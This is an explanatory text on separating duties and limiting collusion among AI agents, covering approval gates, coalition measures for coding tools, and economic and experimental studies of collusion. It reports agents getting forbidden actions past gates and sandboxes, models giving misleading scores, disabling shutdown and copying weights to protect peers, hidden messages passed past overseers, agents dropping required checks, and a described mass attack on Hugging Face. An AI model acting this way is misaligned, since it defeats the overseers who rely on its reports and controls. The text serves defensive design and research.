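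A human should approve any change to a reserved rule before it takes effect, and the most serious changes could require two signatures, as in the AAM/5C model. The reviewer needs the old and new wording, the past cases whose outcome would change, and a list of any permissions the draft would widen. A reviewer who received a hundred drafts a week would end up approving them as a formality, so the legislative agent should have a limit on how many it can submit. Rules that agents can change themselves still need a log of changes and an easy way to restore the previous version.

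An expiry date forces someone to decide whether a rule is still useful. If agents adopt $a$ rules a month, each lasts $L$ months, and humans renew a share $s$ of them each time, the number in force settles at

$$N = \frac{aL}{1-s}$$

If the shop adds two rules a month, each rule expires after six months, and half of the expiring rules are renewed each time, the total levels off at about 24. Without expiry, the shop would have 48 rules after two years, and the number would keep rising. The case for expiry dates is based on this kind of reasoning rather than on the experiments.

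Permissions can expire automatically, since the worst result is a delay. Restraints that protect customers should stay in force until a human has reviewed them. Otherwise, the ownership test could lapse because someone missed a reminder.

### When a fixed policy is enough

Many systems don't need a legislative agent. AgentCity is meant for agents that belong to different owners, where no single party has the authority to set the rules. A company that owns all its agents can set the rules itself and doesn't need them to vote. A fixed rule is also usually enough when a requirement is exact enough for a policy gate.

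In Kumar and colleagues' second study, a hand-written program of 20 lines eliminated every Blue agent by turn 8 of the grid game, and no evolved set of hostile rules matched that result. The strongest defence they tested was a change to the game. Lone attacks succeeded 5 percent of the time instead of 25 percent, and only attacks with an ally nearby were likely to work. With this change, Red's average deficit grew from 0.27 to 0.66 points, although Blue's rules stayed the same.

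A legislative agent is more useful when there are many cases with known answers and the right rule varies between them. For example, what counts as private information differs between legal, financial and medical documents. The shop may meet only one new kind of fault a month. A developer can write a rule for it in an afternoon, perhaps with a model's help on the wording, and the agents don't need the power to change that rule.

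## Separating duties through permissions

Even a well-written rule does little good if one agent has all the permissions needed to break it. Separation of duties splits those permissions between several parties. The idea is much older than computers. Qishuai Jing, an independent researcher, tested it on AI agents in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* and named the design after the Three Departments of imperial China, where one office drafted orders, another reviewed them and a third carried them out.

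### From bookkeeping to computer security

Businesses separate duties mainly to guard against fraud and error. *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (Sandhu, 1990) gives the example of a cheque. A clerk prepares a voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a different clerk issues the cheque. Issuing a fraudulent cheque would therefore require three people to collude.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, describes an early version of separation of duties in computing, called "separation of privilege". In a passage quoted in Shostack's *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*, they explain that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one. Different people, organisations or programs can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. If two AI agents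 run on the same model, however, they could make a correlated error and both accept the same forged invoice, so a single deception could still defeat the separation.

In 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that security research had concentrated on military secrecy and neglected the accuracy of commercial records. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, they proposed a policy that combined separation of duties, an audit trail and "well-formed transactions". A well-formed transaction takes records from one correct state to another. For example, a clerk can run an approved payment program but can't type a new balance into an account. NIST's current catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, lists separation of duties as control AC-5.

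### Static and dynamic separation

Static separation fixes in advance which permissions the same agent can never hold together. For example, an agent that can approve invoices can never release payments. Under dynamic separation, the same agent can do both, but not for the same invoice.

A static rule is easy to audit because the list of permissions shows whether it holds. A dynamic rule also needs a record of who has already handled each item. Sandhu proposed storing that record in the item itself. A new voucher lists each step and the role that can take it: prepare (clerk), approve (supervisor), issue (clerk). As people complete the steps, the software replaces each role with a name. If Tom prepared the voucher, the software won't let him issue the cheque.

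According to Sandhu, Clark and Wilson considered dynamic separation so difficult that it should be optional at most, but Sandhu disagreed. Nash and Poland described a dynamic policy from commercial practice that software could enforce efficiently, but the mechanisms in the US government's security criteria could not enforce it alone.

Offices need dynamic separation largely because staff cover for each other. A supervisor who fills in for a clerk at lunch, for example, must not approve a voucher he prepared himself. Agents don't need this kind of cover, and another one is easy to start, so a designer can usually give each permission to a different agent and keep the simpler static rule.

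Dynamic rules depend on telling one party from another, which also creates a weakness specific to agents. If an agent can start a copy of itself and the software counts the copy as a new party, the copy can approve what the original prepared. The software should therefore treat an agent and everything it starts as one party.

One kind of dynamic rule is still worth having. Sandhu notes that a supervisor who opened an account should not approve cheques charged to it. Similarly, an agent that added a supplier or changed its bank details should not approve that supplier's invoices.

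### A system that pays supplier invoices

Suppose the shop from the earlier examples uses agents to pay its suppliers. Approving an invoice means confirming that the shop ordered the goods, received them and owes the amount. Releasing the payment means sending the money, and recording it means entering it in the accounts.

| Role | Approve | Release | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning agent | No | No | No |
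| Approval agent | Yes | No | No |
| Payment agent | No | Yes, for approved invoices | No |
| Bookkeeping agent | No | No | Yes |
| Auditor | No | No | No, but can read everything |

An improper payment is one that the shop doesn't owe. The smallest coalition that can make one depends on how the shop arranges permissions.

| Arrangement | Smallest coalition |
|---|---|
| The same agent approves and releases | One agent |
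| Different agents approve and release | Two agents, the approval agent and the payment agent |
| Different agents approve and release, but the planning agent can instruct both | One agent, the planning agent |

The planning agent has no permissions in the table of roles, but it could still make a payment by itself if the approval and payment agents take its word. For example, it could tell the approval agent that the goods for invoice 311 have arrived, and then tell the payment agent to pay. An auditor who read only the table would miss this problem.

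Sandhu dealt with a version of this problem in 1990. Sandhu wanted to keep separate programs for preparing, approving and issuing a cheque, though some people argued that one program might as well do all three once programs made the decisions. No one programmer would be able to modify all three programs. A planning agent's instructions now control much of what program code controlled then, so no agent should be able to write the instructions for both approval and release.

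The shop can bring the smallest coalition back to two by letting the planning agent send only an invoice number. The approval agent then looks up the order and the delivery in records that the planning agent can't edit. The payment agent acts on an approval stored by software and ignores any claim of approval in a message.

Separating duties also depends on what the payment agent's tool can do. Sandhu's principle was that people should change an account only as a side effect of handling a voucher, and a tool that pays one approved invoice follows it. A general tool for transferring money would break the principle because the payment agent could then pay anyone without an approval, and the smallest coalition would again be one agent.

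Giving the bookkeeping to a separate agent increases the number of agents needed to hide an improper payment, though not the number needed to make one. If the payment agent also kept the accounts, it could record a false payment as an ordinary purchase. With a separate bookkeeping agent, making and hiding the payment takes three agents, as in the cheque example.

### A formal measure of separation

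*AuthorityLens* turns this way of counting into a set of measures. The auditor lists the outcomes that matter, such as a completed payment, and the participants, which can be people or agents. A coalition is minimal if it can bring about an outcome and would fail without any one of its members. For a configuration $C$, meaning a fixed set of settings and permissions, $\mathcal{H}_C(x)$ contains the minimal coalitions for outcome $x$ in every situation that the configuration allows. The smallest has

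$$m_C(x) = \min_{S \in \mathcal{H}_C(x)} |S|$$

members. Because the minimum covers every situation, a payment system that lets one agent pay alone during holidays scores one, however strict it is for the rest of the year.

Two further measures describe the whole system. If $X$ is the list of outcomes and $X_C$ contains those that are possible under the configuration, then

$$v_C = \frac{|X_C|}{|X|}, \qquad \bar{m}_C = \frac{1}{|X_C|}\sum_{x \in X_C} m_C(x)$$

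Here $v_C$ is the share of outcomes the system can produce, and $\bar{m}_C$ is the average number of participants they require. The authority of one participant $p$ is

$$a_C(p) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \frac{1}{d_C(p,x)}$$

where $d_C(p,x)$ is the size of the smallest minimal coalition that includes $p$. An outcome that $p$ can't help to produce adds nothing.

This example uses three outcomes for the shop: paying an invoice, recording a payment, and changing a supplier's bank details. No agent can do the last. With approval and release split, $v_C$ is 2/3. Paying takes two agents and recording takes one, so $\bar{m}_C$ is 1.5. The approval agent and the payment agent each score 1/6. The bookkeeping agent scores 1/3, twice as much as the agent that sends the money, because every outcome has equal weight. *AuthorityLens* allows other weights, which a shop would certainly want.

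The measure would not detect the problem with the planning agent. It counts participants whose own action or decision is necessary for the outcome, and usually treats earlier delegation as preparation. It also counts every reviewer as a separate participant, regardless of its independence or diligence. The arrangement in which the planning agent instructs both of the others would therefore score two. An auditor can correct for this by counting each agent together with all the agents it can direct. If $D(S)$ is the coalition $S$ plus every agent that its members can direct, the adjusted number is

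$$m'_C(x) = \min\{|S| : D(S) \supseteq M \text{ for some } M \in \mathcal{H}_C(x)\}$$

The planning agent can direct the approval agent and the payment agent, so $D(S)$ includes both and the adjusted number is one. An agent should count as directing another if it writes the other agent's instructions, replaces it, or gives it facts it cannot check.

### How three coding tools distribute authority

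*AuthorityLens* applies its measures to three programming tools: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode. It uses 13 configurations and 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file, granting access or deploying software. The table shows ten of the configurations.

| Configuration | Possible outcomes | Outcomes one participant can produce | Average participants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, user approves | 597 | 318 | 1.47 |
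| Codex, model approves | 597 | 318 | 1.47 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 599 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, build mode | 537 | 537 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, plan mode | 537 | 537 | 1.00 |
| Gemini CLI, default | 552 | 79 | 1.86 |
| Gemini CLI, default with model review | 552 | 11 | 2.84 |
| Gemini CLI, "Yolo" mode | 552 | 545 | 1.01 |
| Gemini CLI, "Yolo" with model review | 552 | 11 | 1.99 |
| Gemini CLI, plan mode | 76 | 69 | 1.09 |

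Full access in Codex adds only two outcomes, but the main agent no longer needs anyone's agreement for the 279 outcomes that previously required two participants.

Judging a role by its name is risky, as the two plan modes show. OpenCode's plan mode restricts the ordinary file-editing tool but keeps the command line, and the agent can still produce every outcome available in build mode. Gemini CLI's plan mode removes the command line, and the number of possible outcomes drops from 552 to 76. The command line is the first permission to check because it can substitute for hundreds of others.

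Adding agents often duplicates authority instead of separating it, which *AuthorityLens* calls authority replication. When Codex starts additional assistants, each has the same authority as the original. OpenCode's Explore agent, meant for looking through code, can produce all 537 outcomes by itself.

A reviewer can also have too many powers. The model that approves requests in Codex can produce 134 of the outcomes by itself. Of these, 104 only involve reading, but a designer who thinks of the reviewer as a passive check would probably not expect the other 30.

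The researchers also found that an agent could avoid some of the checks on individual commands in Codex and OpenCode, and they reported this privately to both projects in September 2026. The consequences depended on whether the tool had a sandbox, which limits the files and other resources that a program can reach, whatever command it runs. In Codex, the sandbox blocked the agent from deleting files outside the project without a second participant. OpenCode had no such sandbox, so the agent could delete them alone.

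These numbers describe what is possible in particular versions of the tools, not how often it happens. If the researchers missed a route, fewer participants may be needed than the table shows, but not more. Codex gets the same score whether the approver is a human or a model, although the two can fail in very different ways.

### Jing's planner, gate, executor and auditor

Jing tested whether the controls hold up against an agent that is trying to get past them, which counting coalitions doesn't show. Four roles sit between the agent and the operating system. A planner drafts each action, and a policy gate with 17 rules decides on it. If the gate refers an action to a human, no reply counts as a refusal. An executor with the necessary privileges carries out only the actions that the gate has cleared, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule. The agent can't write to the gate, its rules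 or the log.

An approval in this system covers one exact action and works once. In the shop's case, an approval to pay €4,200 for invoice 311 could not cover a payment of €42,000, or the same payment twice. Jing added both limits only after tests showed that earlier versions lacked them.

The benchmark has 313 cases:

- 54 harmless tasks
- 74 openly dangerous operations
- 122 attempts to get a forbidden action past the gate
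- 31 attempts to misuse an approval
- 32 cases with a broken component, such as a missing policy file

Jing assumes that the agent itself is the attacker. The main results leave out five of the 122 attempts because they could never have run.

| Controls | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 0% |
| A gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
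| All four roles and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

Separating the roles accounts for less of the protection than the table suggests. Without controls, 115 of the 117 attacks succeeded. The simple gate stopped 64 of those, the rest of the four-role design stopped 15 more, and the sandbox stopped another 27. Moving from the simple gate to the full design also changed several things at once, so the gain of 15 can't be attributed to separating the roles.

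The cases of misused approvals give clearer evidence for a separate executor. In one comparison, the system blocked 61.3 percent of attempts to misuse an approval. Having the executor itself check that the content about to run matched the approved content, with no other change, raised this to 90.3 percent.

The 7.7 percent figure is the share of the 117 tested attacks that get through, not the chance that any one attack succeeds, because the gate gives the same result each time an attack is repeated. An agent that tried ten of these attacks at random would have about a 57 percent chance of including at least one that works. The system should therefore stop an agent after a few refusals.

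The figure also comes from a model of the sandbox's behaviour. Jing re-ran 94 attacks on the real system, and 66 of them produced a usable test of the sandbox. Five of those 66 (7.6 percent) had an effect. The close match to the modelled figure looks like a coincidence, because the five attacks that succeeded included none of the five that the model predicted. Only one of the five was a real escape from the sandbox. A paired comparison of 88 attacks gives stronger evidence that the sandbox works. Switching it off let 45 more attacks through and blocked none that had got through before.

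The sandbox also blocked six of the 54 harmless tasks, while the gate refused none. With so few tasks, the true rate of harmless tasks being refused could be anywhere from about 5 to 22 percent. The sandbox blocked the six because it allowed changes in a smaller area than the gate's list of permitted locations. Matching the two boundaries should prevent many of these refusals.

### Models told to ask for approval

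Jing also tested models without the architecture. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra each judged 150 of the cases five times, with a prompt that required explicit approval before any dangerous action. Together they allowed 78.1 percent of the dangerous operations and 94.7 percent of the attempts to bypass the rule.

These figures make the models look worse than they were, because Jing counts a request for approval as permission. It assumes that nobody else is present and the agent grants its own request. But a model that stops to ask a human has followed the prompt. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on the dangerous operations because it never refused outright, yet it asked for approval in about a third of all its answers.

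The same counting method applies to the architecture, which wrongly allowed 23.0 percent of dangerous operations even with the sandbox. Comparing 78.1 with 23.0 percent is therefore reasonably fair, although the models judged a smaller sample of cases. The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer in all five runs for only 48.7 to 71.3 percent of cases, depending on the model.

The study has other limits. It is a preprint by a single author, who built both the system and the benchmark and tested them on one Windows computer. It doesn't cover collusion between agents, or an agent persuading a human to approve something harmful. Jing also assumes that the attacker can't alter the gate, the rules or the log. This depends on the sandbox, as Jing discovered when it was switched off and two attacks reached the live system and deleted a protected file.

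### Three powers in the AAM/5C model

Jing's gate both decides on an action and issues the approval. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) assigns these two powers to different parts of the system. In its AAM/5C model, one layer of agents proposes actions. A policy engine decides on them under signed rules, and a security layer issues a token for each action the engine allows. A checkpoint verifies the token before anything runs. For example, agents might propose rerouting network traffic to increase sales on a website. If a rule bans routing changes while new software is going live, the engine rejects the proposal, the security layer issues no token, and the agents have to find another way.

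Splitting the decision from the token prevents a faulty security layer from approving an action that the engine has refused. But a harmful action doesn't require all three powers to cooperate, because one can be enough. Goujon acknowledges that an attacker who takes over the agent governing the policy layer can widen what the system permits without any help. The security layer also supplies some of the facts that the engine relies on, so it can distort the engine's decisions even though it can't make them.

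Goujon applies separation to the staff as well. The person who writes a set of policies can't audit the same set, but can audit someone else's. Loosening a policy takes two signatures, while either signatory can tighten one immediately. This asymmetry makes sense because a mistaken restriction usually causes only a delay. The whole model is a proposal, however. Goujon calls the argument against collusion heuristic and reports no measurements, and the book has not been peer reviewed.

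### Keeping a complete log

Separation of duties depends on being able to find out later who did what. NIST's catalogue also has a control, AU-9, for protecting audit records from unauthorised changes and deletion. Jing found that a log can lose records without any tampering.

The log recorded every action in full when one process wrote to it at a time. It lost 9.66 percent of the records when two processes wrote at once, 21.93 percent with four, and 31.32 percent with eight. If eight of the shop's payment agents shared such a log, nearly a third of their entries could be missing, and an auditor could not tell a lost entry from one that an agent had deliberately left out.

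Jing fixed this by making each process lock the log, write its entry in one piece and confirm that it had reached the disk. No records were lost in repeated tests with up to eight writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The software that read the log also skipped damaged entries without reporting them, so a separate check has to count them.

Logs take longer to search as they grow, which affects the whole system because the gate and the executor look up approvals there. A system that makes a few hundred decisions a day reaches 50,000 entries within months. At that size, finding a recent approval took 164 milliseconds. Searching backwards from the newest entry cut this to less than one millisecond.

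In the shop, the software that carries out a payment should log it at that moment, and neither the payment agent nor the bookkeeping agent should be able to edit the log. The auditor can then compare the log and the accounts with the bank's statement, which none of the agents wrote.

### The order of steps

Permissions are easier to split before the agents start running because, once running, each agent comes to depend on the permissions it has.

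1. List the outcomes that would do harm, before looking at any tools. The shop's list would include paying an invoice it doesn't owe, paying one twice, sending a supplier's money to the wrong account and removing a record.

2. Decide how many parties each outcome should require. Two agents may be enough for a small payment. A large one, or any change to a supplier's bank details, should need a person as well.

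3. Start every agent with no permissions and add only what its job requires, using the narrowest tool that works. Give no agent a set of permissions that produces one of the listed outcomes by itself.

4. Look for other routes to the same outcomes, especially the command line, accounts that are already logged in, and agents that other agents can start.

5. Check who can direct the agents whose agreement is necessary. If one agent can write the instructions for two of them, replace either of them or supply facts that they can't verify, count them as one party and change the arrangement.

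6. Enforce the split in software. The gate and the sandbox should have the same boundaries. Each approval should cover one exact action and expire after a single use, and the executor should check it again and record that use itself.

7. Set up the log, with a lock for simultaneous writers, a count of damaged entries and an outside record to compare it with.

8. Try to make an improper payment, using test accounts. Jing found four faults by running attacks and none by reviewing the design. One fault made the system look safer than it was, because a programming error blocked legitimate requests and appeared in the results as strictness.

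9. Count the smallest coalitions again after every change to a model, tool or permission. Require two people to approve any change that makes a coalition smaller.

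## Reducing collusion between agents in different roles

Splitting permissions can ensure that an improper payment requires two agents, but it doesn't stop those two from cooperating. If the shop's approval agent and payment agent let each other's bad work through, the shop is no better protected than it would be with one agent, even though it pays for two. Economists have studied this problem in human organisations for decades, and several experiments now test it with language models.

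### Explicit, tacit and hidden collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation by Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), defines AI collusion broadly as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Collusion is explicit when the agents communicate about what they are doing, and tacit when each one adjusts to the other's behaviour without any agreement. Agents can also hide an agreement inside messages that look ordinary to everyone else. The table shows how each type of collusion, and a correlated error, might look in the shop.

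| Type | Example | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit collusion | The payment agent asks the approval agent to overlook a missing delivery note, and it agrees | The request and the reply |
| Tacit collusion | Each agent passes the other's work because strict checks would lower both their scores | A pattern of easy approvals |
| Hidden collusion | The agents make the same deal in what look like routine updates | Harmless-looking messages |
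| Correlated error | Both agents mistake a payment reminder for a new invoice | The same mistake twice |

Hammond and colleagues note that two agents' decisions can match because of a common cause as well as communication. To tell a correlated error from collusion, an auditor can give the work that the supervisor wrongly approved to a copy of the supervisor's model that has never dealt with the worker. If the copy also approves it, a correlated error is more likely. If the copy rejects it, something in the history between the two agents probably led to the approval.

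Tacit collusion doesn't require advanced AI. German petrol stations began adopting pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and Hammond and colleagues cite a study in which adoption raised margins by 28 percent in markets with two competitors. They also cite an experiment on hidden collusion, in which GPT-4 got a secret message past an equally capable overseer 26 percent of the time. GPT-3.5 succeeded 18 percent of the time, and GPT-2 never did. These models are now old, so the increase in success rate with capability matters more than the exact figures.

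### What a supervisor gains by staying silent

The economist Jean Tirole analysed collusion between a supervisor and a worker in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). An owner can't see how productive a worker could be, so the owner hires a supervisor to find out. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence that the worker could produce more, and can hide this evidence but can't invent any. The worker gains if the evidence stays hidden, and so has a reason to offer the supervisor something in return for hiding it.

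In the textbook form of the model, suppose the worker gains $G$ if the supervisor stays silent, and a share $k$ of any secret payment reaches the supervisor. To keep the supervisor honest, the owner has to offer a reward $r$ for reporting that is at least as large as the best bribe:

$$r \ge kG$$

The owner can raise the reward, but this costs money. The owner can also reduce the worker's stake in the report, for example by making pay depend less on results, but this weakens the worker's incentive to work hard.

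In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999), Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort modelled splitting a supervisor's job between two regulators. Each sees only part of the evidence about a firm, which limits what either can offer the firm in a secret deal. As a simplified example, suppose a false invoice is worth €1,000 to whoever sent it. A single supervisor who sees both the order and the delivery record can guarantee that the invoice gets paid, so that supervisor's silence is worth up to €1,000. If two supervisors see one record each, and the second has a 50% chance of reporting the fraud, the first one's silence is worth at most €500. A smaller reward is then enough to keep each supervisor honest, though the shop must fund two of them. The benefit disappears if the two supervisors can make a joint deal.

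A badly designed score can give a supervisor a reason to overlook a worker's faults even without a bribe. If both earn credit for finished tasks, the supervisor loses credit whenever it reports a fault. A supervisor's score should therefore depend on whether its verdicts turn out to be right, and never on how much work it approves.

### Whether many agents make collusion harder

Drexler's open agency depends on critics that don't collude with planners, an assumption he defended in *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022). AI systems can deceive people only if every system that could expose the deception goes along with it, and each additional system might refuse. Differences in knowledge, abilities and roles make it harder for the systems to find a plan that suits all of them. Designers can also limit the systems' memory and communication, or reward them for finding faults in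 one another's work.

If each of 20 agents has a 10 percent chance of exposing a scheme, and these chances are independent, the probability that none of them exposes it is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12 percent.

One reply is that 20 copies of the same model are not independent of each other. Hammond and colleagues describe how an agent facing a very similar agent could reason that the other will probably make the same choice, and so cooperate without communicating. A worker could likewise expect a copy of itself to let pass a shortcut that it would let pass itself. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, suggest that being copies of one model may help agents coordinate better than groups of people do. This reply doesn't refute Drexler's argument, which is about diverse systems, but it does mean that many agents with different job titles may not meet his conditions.

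In *How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected to Drexler's earlier plan for AI services. He argues that if a system of many parts can solve a very hard problem, at least one part must be doing the difficult thinking. Making that part safe is then the original alignment problem, whether or not the parts collude.

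A defender of open agencies can answer that the powerful part only proposes plans, while other parts and people decide. This answer works if those deciding can check the plans well enough to notice a harmful one. If only its author can understand a plan, splitting the roles adds little, and Soares's objection still applies. The objection matters little for paying invoices, where the checks are easy, but much more for something like designing a new AI model.

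### Written bans and enforced penalties

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, worry that agents that behave well alone can still end up colluding when they interact, which an audit of each agent would miss. They therefore propose governing the group with outside rules and penalties. In a companion paper with the same main title, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on agents running two rival firms.

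Both firms sell the same two products. In each round, each agent chooses how much of each product to make, and the price follows from the total quantity $Q$:

$$P = \alpha - \frac{Q}{\beta}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed numbers that describe demand. The agents therefore set quantities, not prices. They can't send each other messages, but they can see past quantities, prices, profits and market shares. They can collude by dividing the market, so that each firm dominates one product and leaves the other product to its rival.

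The researchers rated collusion from 0 to 4, based on how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product, compared with what independent competitors would do. Some pairs of agents had no rules, while others had a prompt that banned collusion and market division. In the last condition, software monitored the market and issued warnings, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit, and in rare cases a suspension. The table shows results from 90 runs per condition, using same-model and mixed pairs of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

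| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion level | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban had almost no effect on average. It lowered the level for pairs of Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for pairs of GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60. Penalties lowered the level in all six combinations of models. But the threat of penalties alone was not enough, since the software issued 427 fines and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one warning or penalty.

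The main weakness is that the software monitored the same measures the researchers used to score collusion, so the agents may have learned to keep those measures low without competing much harder. The agents also received a notice each round about their status and how to recover from a penalty, so the main comparison can't separate the effect of the fines from the effect of regular feedback. Total profits were 16 percent lower than without rules, but the fines account for part of the drop.

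Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition for penalties to deter collusion:

$$pS \ge \Delta\pi$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the evidence triggers a penalty, $S$ is the expected cost of the penalty, and $\Delta\pi$ is the extra profit from one round of collusion. If collusion earns an agent an extra $300 and the chance of a penalty is one half, the penalty has to cost at least $600. A scheme may run for several rounds before anyone detects it. The first penalty or warning took effect around the fifth round on average, so it is safer to base the penalty on all the profit earned by then.

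Researchers differ on how much agents should know about the monitoring. In the experiment, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues publish the rules and tell the agents which kinds of behaviour the software watches. Tomašev and colleagues would withhold the details of monitoring from all agents to make it harder to game. A reasonable compromise, which neither paper tests, is to publish the rules and penalties but keep the detector's thresholds and the choice of cases to audit secret.

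### Models that protect or excuse other models

Tirole's supervisor colludes for gain, but models sometimes protect another agent without any reward. Potter and colleagues studied this in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) with eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In one task, another agent's answers deserved a low score, but the model scoring them knew that a low score would lead to that agent's shutdown. In another task, the model had to clear files from a server that also held the other agent's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

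All eight models sometimes acted to protect the other agent without being asked. They gave misleading scores, switched off the shutdown mechanism or copied the weights elsewhere. The rates reached 99 percent in some cases and were higher when the model had a record of good cooperation with the other agent. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that the models learned about the relationship from documents they came across during the task (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026).

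The same article mentions Google DeepMind research that traced earlier findings of self-preservation largely to the wording of the prompts. That research concerned different experiments, but it is a good reason to want replications. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios but reproduced its size less consistently. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20.

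The replication also replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, protection of the human and of the AI did not differ significantly. This is evidence against the idea that models are loyal to other AIs in particular. They may just be reluctant to cause a colleague's removal, though the experiment didn't investigate why.

Whatever the reason, a designer can reduce the pressure on a supervisor by not telling it what a low score will lead to, and by having fixed software apply the threshold. The supervisor also doesn't need a record of how helpful the worker has been. These changes follow from the experiment's design, but nobody seems to have tested them as remedies.

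Models judge their own actions more leniently than those of other models. In a simulation where a model could leak confidential documents by email, Khullar and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own earlier action. In another test, this bias made a model five times as likely to approve a code patch that followed malicious instructions hidden in the code. The bias was much weaker or absent when the action came from another model. Like collusion, this bias gets bad actions approved, but it requires no plan or second agent.

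### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

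By Hammond and colleagues' definition, this was explicit collusion on a large scale. The agents already shared an interest in a score, so no one had to bribe them. About 500 agents did not join the attack, but it went ahead anyway, which casts some doubt on the idea that a large group will contain someone who exposes a scheme. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, so there is no sign that a warning from one of the other agents reached anyone in time.

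The incident isn't a fair test of Drexler's proposal, because the agents were taking an evaluation, not supervising one another, and presumably had similar models and goals. It is better evidence about isolation. Two agents aren't necessarily isolated just because a design diagram shows no connection between them. To test whether they are, someone has to look for any file store, website or service that one agent can write to and another can read, and the software has to block or record the exchange.

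### Stopping collusion that has already formed

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested what happens when an operator notices collusion and tries to stop it. Two agents each checked a Python function for bugs, then accepted or rejected the other's work. A rule allowed them to accept only after reading the other agent's complete log. The logs ran from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, but messages could hold only 200, so an agent that followed the rule had to reject everything. Each correct verdict on the other's work earned 10 points, so accepting usually earned points. Cahyono counted a round as collusive when both agents accepted.

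The agents jointly dropped a required check because it lowered their score, which is what a designer has to worry about with a worker and a supervisor. "Collusion" is a rather strong word, though, for ignoring a rule that blocks good work.

Cahyono saved the histories of 45 pairs of agents after they had started colluding, then restarted each history with one change. The table shows how often both agents kept accepting.

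| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward ends and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for each improper acceptance | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward ends and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

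The reward started the collusion, but the agents' memory kept it going. Tirole's supervisor, by contrast, would stop colluding as soon as it no longer gained from staying silent. Removing only part of the memory usually did not end the collusion, which continued in eight of nine combinations of model and deleted part. The exception was GPT-6-Luna without its past chat.

When Cahyono replaced one agent with a fresh copy and ended the reward, the new agent never accepted unverified work. This also shows that the original approvals weren't a correlated error. The remaining agent still accepted such work in 56 to 99 percent of its verdicts, depending on the model. If the reward continued, the new agent soon learned to accept it too. In the Gemini runs, the pair colluded within five rounds in 13 of 15 cases, compared with 4 of 15 when both agents were fresh.

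The most effective change was to fix the original problem by letting the channel carry complete logs. Agents that had been colluding then read the logs, and they accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. The models were small and the tasks simple, so the exact rates may not carry over. Still, an operator should find out whether a check is possible before punishing two agents for skipping it.

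### Countermeasures and the evidence for them

**Different models** offer only limited protection against collusion. In the market experiment, mixed pairs colluded about as much as pairs of the same model, and GPT-5 Mini with Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average collusion level without rules, at 3.60. In Cahyono's experiment, collusion returned in 69 of 90 runs despite a newcomer that used another company's model. A second model is still worth having because it doesn't make all the same errors as the first.

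**Restricted channels** have had mixed results. The market agents couldn't exchange messages but still divided the market, because each could see what the other produced. Restricting messages therefore can't prevent tacit collusion, but it can help against explicit collusion. Cahyono cites an auction experiment in which monitoring and message limits together reduced coordination, and another study in which a private channel let agents form coalitions that harmed their team. But Cahyono's own results suggest that a channel shouldn't be so narrow that agents can't pass on the evidence needed for a proper check. Tomašev and colleagues suggest routing messages between groups of agents through a monitored gateway, which would still let agents share evidence.

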